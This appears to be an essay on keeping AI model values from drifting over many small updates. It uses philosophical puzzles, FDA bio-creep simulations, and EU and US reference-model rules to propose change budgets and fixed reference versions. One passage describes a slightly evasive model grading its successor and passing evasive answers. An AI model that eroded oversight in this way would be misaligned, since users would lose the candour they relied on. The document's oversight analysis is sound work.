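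In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit calls Methuselah the more important case but tests Lewis's theory on an easier one, a person who divides into two. According to Lewis, two persons, here called Ann and Beth, were present all along and shared their stages until the division. Before the division, their shared stage is directly related to Beth's later life as well as to Ann's. If that relation is what matters in survival, Beth's later life gives Ann what matters. If identity is what matters, it doesn't, because Beth's later life isn't part of Ann's. So the relation and identity can't both be what matters.

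Lewis would reply that the shared stage and Beth's later stages belong to one person, Beth. Parfit answers that this is the wrong person, since the question was about Ann. He also finds it strange to say that an ordinary individual is two people only because of what will happen later.

Both complaints apply to overlapping groups of versions. If a gap of up to 10 points counts as the same values, M5 belongs to one group that runs from M0 to M10 and to another that runs from M5 to M15. M15 has the same values as M5 but is not in the first group, so "the group that M5 belongs to" doesn't identify a single group. M5 would also have belonged to only one group if development had stopped at M10, but after M40 it belongs to six, although nothing about M5 has changed.

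Parfit states a condition that would remove the conflict. The stages directly related to any stage of a person must be exactly the stages of that person. For versions, this means that M5's group must contain every version close to M5 and no others. All the versions can meet this condition only if closeness is transitive, which it is not in a chain of small changes.

### Sorting the versions into groups

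Lewis's method is one of several ways to sort a chain into groups with the same values. To compare these methods, suppose that two versions count as having the same values if they are at most 10 points apart, which is one of the limits that usage permits. The 41 versions from M0 to M40 form 820 pairs, of which 355 are within this limit (close) and 465 are beyond it (distant). A grouping is wrong about a pair if it separates a close pair or puts a distant pair together.

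| Method | Groups | Close pairs separated | Distant pairs joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining | 1 | 0 | 465 |
| Overlapping groups | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Four separate groups | 4 | 162 | 0 |
| Three separate groups | 3 | 110 | 15 |

Chaining puts two versions in the same group whenever a series of close pairs links them. Every version is close to the next, so all 41 end up in one group, including M0 and M40. This method sorts versions by continuity, and it produces every possible mistake of the second kind.

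Lewis's overlapping groups run from M0 to M10, from M1 to M11, and so on up to M30 to M40. Every close pair shares at least one group, and no group contains a distant pair. But most versions belong to several groups, and each version from M10 to M30 belongs to eleven. "In the same group as" then means the same as "close to", and it fails to be transitive for the same reason. The number of groups also depends on the limit. There would be 33 groups with a limit of 8 points and 26 with a limit of 15.

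A product catalogue or legal register may have to put each version in exactly one group. The four separate groups do this: M0 to M10, M11 to M21, M22 to M32, and M33 to M40. No group contains a distant pair, but the boundaries separate almost half of the close pairs. As with Ferrario's levels, near neighbours such as M10 and M11 can fall into different groups.

Timothy Williamson studied the general problem of a plausible standard of identity that turns out not to be transitive. He looks for the transitive relations nearest to it, in two ways. The first treats closeness as sufficient for sameness, so no close pair may be separated. Chaining is the smallest transitive relation that meets this condition. The second treats closeness as necessary, so no distant pair may be joined. Here he looks for a transitive relation that can't be extended without breaking this rule. The four groups are an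 example, because merging any two of them would join versions more than 10 points apart.

The groups M0 to M5, M6 to M16, M17 to M27, M28 to M38, and M39 to M40 also can't be merged, although they separate 174 close pairs. Minimizing the number of separated pairs doesn't single out one division either. Starting from the other end of the chain gives M30 to M40, M19 to M29, M8 to M18, and M0 to M7, which also separate 162 pairs. Choosing between these divisions therefore requires a criterion other than closeness.

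De Clercq and Horsten (2005), in *Closer*, build on Williamson's work and criticise it. They observe that the standards of identity people are most inclined to propose are rarely transitive, so a transitive approximation is often needed. They let the approximation depart from the original standard in both directions, separating some close pairs and joining some distant ones, and judge it by its total number of mistakes. By that measure, the best division of the update chain into unbroken runs has three groups: M0 to M13, M14 to M27, and M28 to M40. It makes 125 mistakes, compared with 162 for the four groups.

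Counting all mistakes equally is reasonable for a catalogue but not for a safety decision. Putting two similar versions in different groups may lead the developer to do an unnecessary review, whereas putting two dissimilar versions in the same group could let customers rely on a version that has lost what they valued. If the second mistake is more than about three and a half times as bad as the first, the four groups are better than the three.

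For someone who approved M0, only the 40 pairs that include M0 matter. The four groups that start at M0 get all of these right, because the first group contains exactly the versions that a direct comparison with M0 would accept. The three groups get three of them wrong by putting M11, M12 and M13 in the same group as M0. The four groups counted from the other end also get three wrong, because they separate M8, M9 and M10 from M0.

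## Choosing the reference version and the stopping point

Drug regulators faced this problem before AI developers did. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Biostatisticians call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates the same process in diagnostic software and compares several choices of reference version.

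### Bio-creep in simulated medical software

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed that manufacturers could write down in advance how they would change a device's software, then make the changes without asking for approval each time. It did not say how to decide which changes are acceptable. Feng and colleagues treated that decision as a series of statistical tests. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. If m_k is the score on measure k, a new version f′ is acceptable compared with a reference f when

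$$m_k(f') \geq m_k(f) - \epsilon \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

The margin ε was 0.05, so an update could lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it improved on the other.

The study compared six approval policies. One approves every update and another approves none, both without testing. Two others test each update at the usual 5% level, one against the last approved version and the other against the first. The remaining two test it against every version approved so far and also limit errors over time. A "bad approval" means approving a version that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. One of these last two policies keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time points below 0.2. The other limits bad approvals in proportion to proven improvements, so it allows more of them while the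 software is getting better.

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points (half the margin) and raised the other by 1.25 (a quarter of the margin), alternating which measure fell. Each change is acceptable on its own, but after two of them, both measures are 1.25 points below where they started. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

| Each update tested against | Versions approved, including the first | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
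|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1.0 | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Last approved version | 9.9 | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| First version | 2.2 | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| All approved versions, number of errors limited | 2.0 | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| All approved versions, ratio of errors limited | 1.9 | 78.2% | 77.7% |

When the last approved version was the only reference, the software lost about 7 points on both measures. The other tests stopped the decline early because a version that is worse than the first on both measures cannot be an improvement on either.

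### Where the first version is a poor reference

In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten time points and improving for ten. Specificity and sensitivity never differed by more than a tenth of a point, so the table shows only specificity.

| Each update tested against | Versions approved, including the first | Final specificity | Average over the run |
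|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1.0 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Nothing, every update approved | 99.0 | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| First version | 43.4 | 74.9% | 76.5% |
| Last approved version | 3.7 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| All approved versions, number of errors limited | 2.9 | 79.9% | 78.6% |

Of the policies that involve testing, testing only against the first version did worst, and its average was barely better than approving every update. The first version scored only 69.7%, so once the software had improved to about 80%, it could lose most of that gain and still beat the first version.

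Testing against the last approved version did best in this simulation, although it had failed in the first. This was partly because it used a more lenient significance level than the policies that limit errors. Also, the proposals here rose or fell on both measures together, so a declining version had no gains to offset its losses. Testing against all approved versions worked well in both simulations, which gives developers a reason to use it if they can't predict which pattern their updates will follow.

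That protection slows improvement. When every proposal was 4 points better on both measures than the version in use, specificity averaged 75.3% under the policy that limits the number of errors, 77.0% with tests against the last approved version, and 79.0% with no tests. All three finished near 80%. The limit on errors also can't apply indefinitely. Each round of tests uses up part of the allowance, which the manufacturer gets back only when that round drops out of the 15-point window. If the window never ended, the allowance would run low and approvals would almost stop. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

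Their guarantees assume that the patients stay much the same. The policy still worked when patients changed but the ranking of versions did not. When the ranking itself kept changing, bad updates looked good when tested, and the software finished with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for software that never changed. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller (68.7% against 71.1%). Lonkar's later proposal for AI agents also depends on representative samples. A chatbot developer should therefore test M0 and the new version on the same current requests, instead of comparing the new version with a score that M0 earned from different users years ago.

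The study used no real devices or patients. The decline follows from the arithmetic of the margin, but its size depends on the settings Feng and colleagues chose.

### What each reference costs

Some of these policies give the same result on the invented chain, because its first version, M0, is also its best. With an 8-point margin, for example, testing against M0 and testing against all approved versions both stop at M8. Suppose a second chain starts at 80% candour, gains one point per update until it reaches 90% at version 10, and then loses one point per update.

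| Reference | Condition for release | Last version released | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | At most 2 points lower | None, the series continues | No limit |
| First version | At most 8 points lower | Version 28 | 72% |
| All approved versions | At most 8 points below any of them | Version 18 | 82% |
| Written standard | At least 80% | Version 20 | 80% |

All four conditions count only losses, so none of them blocks an improvement. This works for a value such as candour if people agree on which direction is better.

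Comparing each version with the previous one is easiest, since both are at hand. It is also the best way to find the cause of a sudden fault, because only one update separates the two. However, this comparison can't limit the total change in values over many updates.

To use the first version as the reference, the developer has to keep it in working order, including its instructions and sampling settings, or at least keep its answers. Comparing later versions with it protects whatever people approved at the start, but not anything the system gained later.

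Testing against all approved versions protects those gains, even those that were partly mistakes. If the 90% score of version 10 came partly from needless bluntness towards grieving users, the developer cannot return to the gentler version that scored 80%. Luck can also make the required score too high. If twenty versions have the same true score and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the highest measured score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Rerunning every old version at each update avoids this problem, but over forty updates that means 820 comparisons instead of 40. Feng and colleagues save some work by testing against the oldest version first and stopping at the first failure. A developer testing a single value could save more by comparing only with M0 and the best version so far.

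A written standard needs no old model, and it can be set higher than M0's performance. But it covers only what people thought to write down, so a good habit of M0's that nobody listed could disappear without violating the standard. The people who grade the answers may also come to apply the standard more leniently.

These weaknesses differ enough that combining references is worth the extra work. Comparing each version with the previous one can catch sudden faults, while comparing it with M0 limits the total loss. SafeAnchor similarly used both the previous model and the original. Where M0 itself fell short on a value, a written minimum is more useful than M0's score.

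### A budget for total change

A change budget is a limit on the gap between any released version and the reference. In the invented chain, the natural budget is 8 points of candour, measured from M0. The budget applies to the gap that remains after each update, so an update that restores 3 points allows 3 more points of loss later. Each value needs its own budget, or a gain in one could offset a loss in another.

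The developer need not compare every version with M0. Suppose the last direct comparison found a gap of g, the budget is B, and the stepwise check limits each update to e. The number of further updates that cannot exceed the budget is

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{B - g}{e} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 8 points and steps of at most 2, the first four updates are safe. M4 turns out to be 4 points from M0, which leaves room for two more. M6 is 6 points away, which leaves room for one. M7 is 7 points away, so M8 needs a direct comparison before its release. M8 passes with a gap of exactly 8, and M9 fails. The developer has made five direct comparisons instead of nine, and would have needed fewer if the updates had done less damage.

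With real tests, g and e should be the highest values that the data leave plausible, not the best estimates. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who releases a version only if a test at the 5% level shows that its gap from M0 is below 8 points, as in a non-inferiority trial. The earlier sample-size formula, with two changes, gives the number of independent items needed per version for an 80% chance of passing. The first z value is 1.64 instead of 1.96, because the test is for a loss only, and the divisor is (B − g)², where g is now the true gap between the versions.

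| Version | True gap from M0 | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 3 points | 300 |
| M4 | 4 points | 500 |
| M5 | 5 points | 940 |
| M6 | 6 points | 2,250 |
| M7 | 7 points | 9,500 |
| M8 | 8 points | No number is enough |

M8 sits exactly on the limit, so it would pass only about 5% of the time, however long the test is. A developer with 1,000 items should expect to stop at about M5. A limit of 8 points therefore allows about 5 points of real change, and the rest covers uncertainty in the test, not uncertainty about where the boundary lies. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce the test uncertainty and allow some more real change.

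The developer would also be wise to leave part of the budget unused. If routine updates use all of it, the developer may have to choose between exceeding the limit and delaying an urgent security fix.

### When to replace the reference

A new version's resemblance to the old reference is never a good enough reason to replace the reference, because doing so starts a new budget. Replacing M0 just once, at M8, would let the series continue to M16.

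Proven superiority is a better reason to change the reference version. Under the ratio policy of Feng and colleagues, a version becomes a "benchmark" only if it tests as better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. If each benchmark is at least as good as the last on every measure and better on at least one, then the same is true of any later benchmark compared with any earlier one, so the series can't get worse except through errors in testing. If an early update had raised candour to 97%, the developer could safely adopt that version as the new reference, and the limit would become stricter.

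The other good reason to replace M0 is a fresh approval. One may be needed if M0 no longer runs on current hardware, or if people have concluded that some of its values were wrong, in which case the previous section treated changing them as rightful. Reviewers should then judge the new candidate against the system's purpose, as they would a first release, and should see the whole change since M0. If a test becomes outdated, the developer can run both M0 and the latest version on a new test, so that is not a reason to replace M0.

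### Safe reference models in the EU

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets providers skip some safety work, such as evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". This formal rule is in the Code's safety chapter, which, according to the European Commission, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

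A model can serve as the reference for a given risk in two ways. Either it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

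- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the reference's, beyond a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference, for instance in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The Code doesn't say explicitly whether a model that passed by comparison can become a reference for the next one, but its wording suggests that it can't. A reference must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the Code. A model that passed by comparison presumably hasn't, since the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped parts of the full assessment if the original reference loses its status.

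A developer could still argue that a model has completed the process once it has met every requirement that applies to it, even if it was exempt from others. Each exempted model could then serve as the reference for the next. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and those increases could add up over a series of models. The stricter reading fits the text better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence.

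Neither reading does much to protect a value such as candour. The condition on benchmarks counts lower scores as safer, which makes sense for skill at hacking but not for telling users the truth. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text with slightly different wording, specifies that these benchmarks measure capabilities. A change in values would therefore have to be covered by the condition on known differences in propensities, and a developer who never tested candour wouldn't know of any.

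### Predicate devices in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer can bring a medical device to market through 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Under the FDA's Special 510(k) programme, a manufacturer can use its own existing device as the predicate for a changed version. Once the FDA clears the changed version, that version can be the predicate for another change. The FDA reviews each step, but the procedure doesn't require a comparison with the first device in the series.

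In December 2022, Congress adopted a stricter rule for predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make agreed changes without a new application. Under the U.S. Code, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan may serve as a predicate. According to FDA slides, later applicants must compare their device with that version. This applies even if the manufacturer has since made forty changes under the plan.

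This stops drift under one plan from spreading into later clearances. A manufacturer can still extend the chain by applying for a new clearance, which would create a new predicate. That resembles the fresh approval described above, except that the new clearance is itself based on a comparison. Separate FDA guidance covers which software changes need a new application.

How to choose a predicate is still partly unsettled. The FDA issued draft guidance on it in September 2023, and an FDA agenda available in February 2026 still listed the topic as "under construction".

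### What developers compare

The EU Code also sets requirements for developers' own safety policies. Samwald and colleagues require each policy to define acceptance criteria, including levels of risk, and to describe the safeguards that each level calls for. Because these standards are written down, they don't change when a new model replaces an old one. The developer can revise them, but has to record how and why in a dated changelog. A template for such policies from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models". A policy that follows it would combine a written standard with a comparison to a reference model, which need not be the immediate predecessor.

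System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, commonly print a new model's scores beside those of one or a few recent models, which makes the latest change easy to see. To follow one value over ten releases, a reader would have to combine several cards, which works only if the test stayed the same. Adding a column with one fixed old version's scores on the current test would solve this, if the developer can still run that version.

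### When every update brings a gain

Developers make updates because they expect to gain something. Suppose each update in the invented chain improves the model's programming by an amount worth 10 units to its users. Suppose also that the harm from lost candour grows, because people can work around an adviser who is slightly evasive but not one who is very evasive. If the kth lost point costs k units, the net value after k updates is

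$$V(k) = 10k - \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

The net benefit peaks at 45 at M9 and M10, falls to zero at M19 and is −420 at M40. An ordinary weighing of harms and benefits leads to stopping at M10, without paradox. But the reviewer has to know that the next update would lose the eleventh point, not the first. A stepwise check shows the same one-point fall for every update. If she counts each fall as one unit of harm against ten of benefit, she will approve all forty.

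### Gandhi's pills

Even a reviewer who sees the total change may misjudge it if the updates change her standards. Scott Alexander describes such a case in his essay *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by 1%, because he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again.

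The original Gandhi might decide on reflection that taking five pills is acceptable. But by the time he considers the sixth, the first five have made him care a little less about pacifism. If each Gandhi can accept a successor who is 5% less reluctant to kill than he is, he will keep taking pills until he becomes a murderer.

Alexander suggests a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that becomes special because people treat it as a dividing line. Gandhi wouldn't have to refuse the first pill, which is nearly free money, but he could swear to take only five. If he doesn't trust his oath, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend and tell the friend to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth pill.

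Unlike Gandhi with his pills, an AI system that others update doesn't choose its own changes. The comparison is closest when the current version helps to judge the next one, for instance by grading its answers. A grader that has become slightly evasive may pass answers that M0 would have marked as evasive. User feedback can have a similar effect if people who wanted candour have left and those who remain prefer reassurance. M0, or people who grade by M0's answers, would be a steadier judge. The equivalent of Gandhi's friend is someone who can refuse a release and whose own standards aren't affected by the updates.

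### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's philosophy paper *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes a case that is harder because the person's preferences don't change. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, so close together that he can't feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down. Each move looks worth making, but the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

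The man prefers each setting to the one before it, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences are not transitive, so standard decision theory treats them as irrational. Quinn thought they were understandable and the theory was at fault. He advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance, when the man can consider the whole series, and then keeping to it. When the man reaches that setting, he will want to go one further. But he knew he would when he made the plan, so the wish gives him no new reason to abandon it.

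Asgeirsson argues in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that Quinn's puzzle differs from the sorites paradox, so we can't solve it just by rejecting the assumption that one more setting never matters. The tolerance principle in a sorites argument is a separate premise that one can reject, but something like it follows from the description of Quinn's case, since each move brings money and no difference that the man can feel. Asgeirsson also argues that the puzzle survives in a logic that limits how far one can chain valid steps. If he is right, the two-step limit from the strict-tolerant logic won't help a reviewer whose every update brings a real gain and no noticeable loss, and she needs a plan for the whole series.

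This description is open to some doubt. Suppose setting 30 feels worse than setting 0, but setting 29 does not. Then the man can discover a difference between 29 and 30 by comparing each with 0, just as comparing M2 and M3 with M0 revealed a difference between them. He has a reason to care about that difference even though he can't feel it when he compares 29 and 30 directly. This doesn't fully remove the puzzle, because his sensations may vary so much from day to day that no particular setting is the first to feel worse. But for a developer with a stored copy of M0 and a large test, whether a loss is noticeable usually depends on which versions are compared.

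Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman offer another answer in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012). The man has a vague project, such as living a life reasonably free of pain, and no single move decides whether he succeeds. He is permitted to go up a setting in any given week, but not in every week. If he ends at 1,000, he has acted irrationally over the whole period, even if no particular move was the mistake. To avoid this, he must at some point pass up a gain he would prefer to take.

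"Keep the original values" looks like a project of this kind. A developer could reasonably stop at any of several versions, but one that continues to M40 has failed, even though no single release was clearly bad. A reviewer who judged each release separately would never find anyone at fault, so someone has to be responsible for the whole series.

On this account, the man needn't stop at exactly the setting he planned, because one earlier or later would do as well. That freedom may suit one person with good judgement. Quinn's fixed stopping point is safer in a company, where many people review releases over several years and each of them can say it isn't quite time to stop.

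### Whether an arbitrary line is rational

A developer who sets the limit at 8 points can't explain why it isn't 9. But in the example with costs and benefits, any stopping point from M5 to M14 secures at least 35 of the 45 available units, while having no stopping point leads to −420. The developer therefore has strong reasons to stop somewhere in that range and only weak reasons to prefer a particular point. Choosing a point without a decisive reason is rational when the alternative is to have none.

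A line can also be arbitrary if it ignores its purpose. Asgeirsson discusses an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring cases "within a reasonable time". Somewhere among many nearly identical defendants, a court will let one prosecution proceed and dismiss the next. This looks unfair, but Endicott points out that a precise limit may be worse if it departs from the reasons for the law. Similarly, a strict minimum of 87% would block a version that scores 86%, even if it repairs a dangerous security fault. This is a good reason to write exceptions into the rule, but not to make the rule vaguer, since the release team would then have to settle every doubtful case under pressure.

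Crossing a line once need not lead to disaster. Asgeirsson notes that respectable slippery slope arguments depend on evidence about what people are likely to do after the first step. For a release limit, the relevant evidence is how the developer has treated its earlier limits.

### Reopening the line

Suppose reviewers add 2 points to the 8-point limit each time an attractive update falls just outside it. After four extensions the limit is 16 points, which allows a version that has clearly lost the original values. Small changes to a rule can add up just as small changes to a model do. Reviewers should therefore compare any proposed limit with the original one, not the current one.

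By Quinn's reasoning, a developer can have reason to move a limit if they discover something they could not have predicted when they set it. For example, they might find that the test had counted rudeness as candour, which would mean the limit was in the wrong place for its own purpose. But the developer could already predict that the next update would bring a gain, or would lie only one point beyond the limit, so neither is a reason to move it.

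Competition is the hardest case. Some developers' safety policies contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let the developer go further than it otherwise would if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe system. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that on 17 July 2026 the EU's AI Office told the Code's signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. One more source of a dangerous capability may add little risk if others already exist, which gives the clauses some justification. But the competitor's latest model is a reference that keeps changing. If two companies each allow themselves to be slightly less safe than the other, safety can fall by any amount in small steps. The justification is even weaker for candour, because a rival chatbot's evasiveness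 doesn't make this one's evasions less harmful to the people who rely on it.

A developer can make reopening the limit difficult but not impossible. It could require a written reason that was not available when it set the limit, and the consent of reviewers who don't answer to the release team. It could also set an outer limit that allows no exceptions. In the invented chain, that would be 15 points, the largest gap allowed under any permissible reading of "the original values". The developer might still have good reasons to release a version beyond that point, but it should then give the model a new name and ask people to approve it as a new product.
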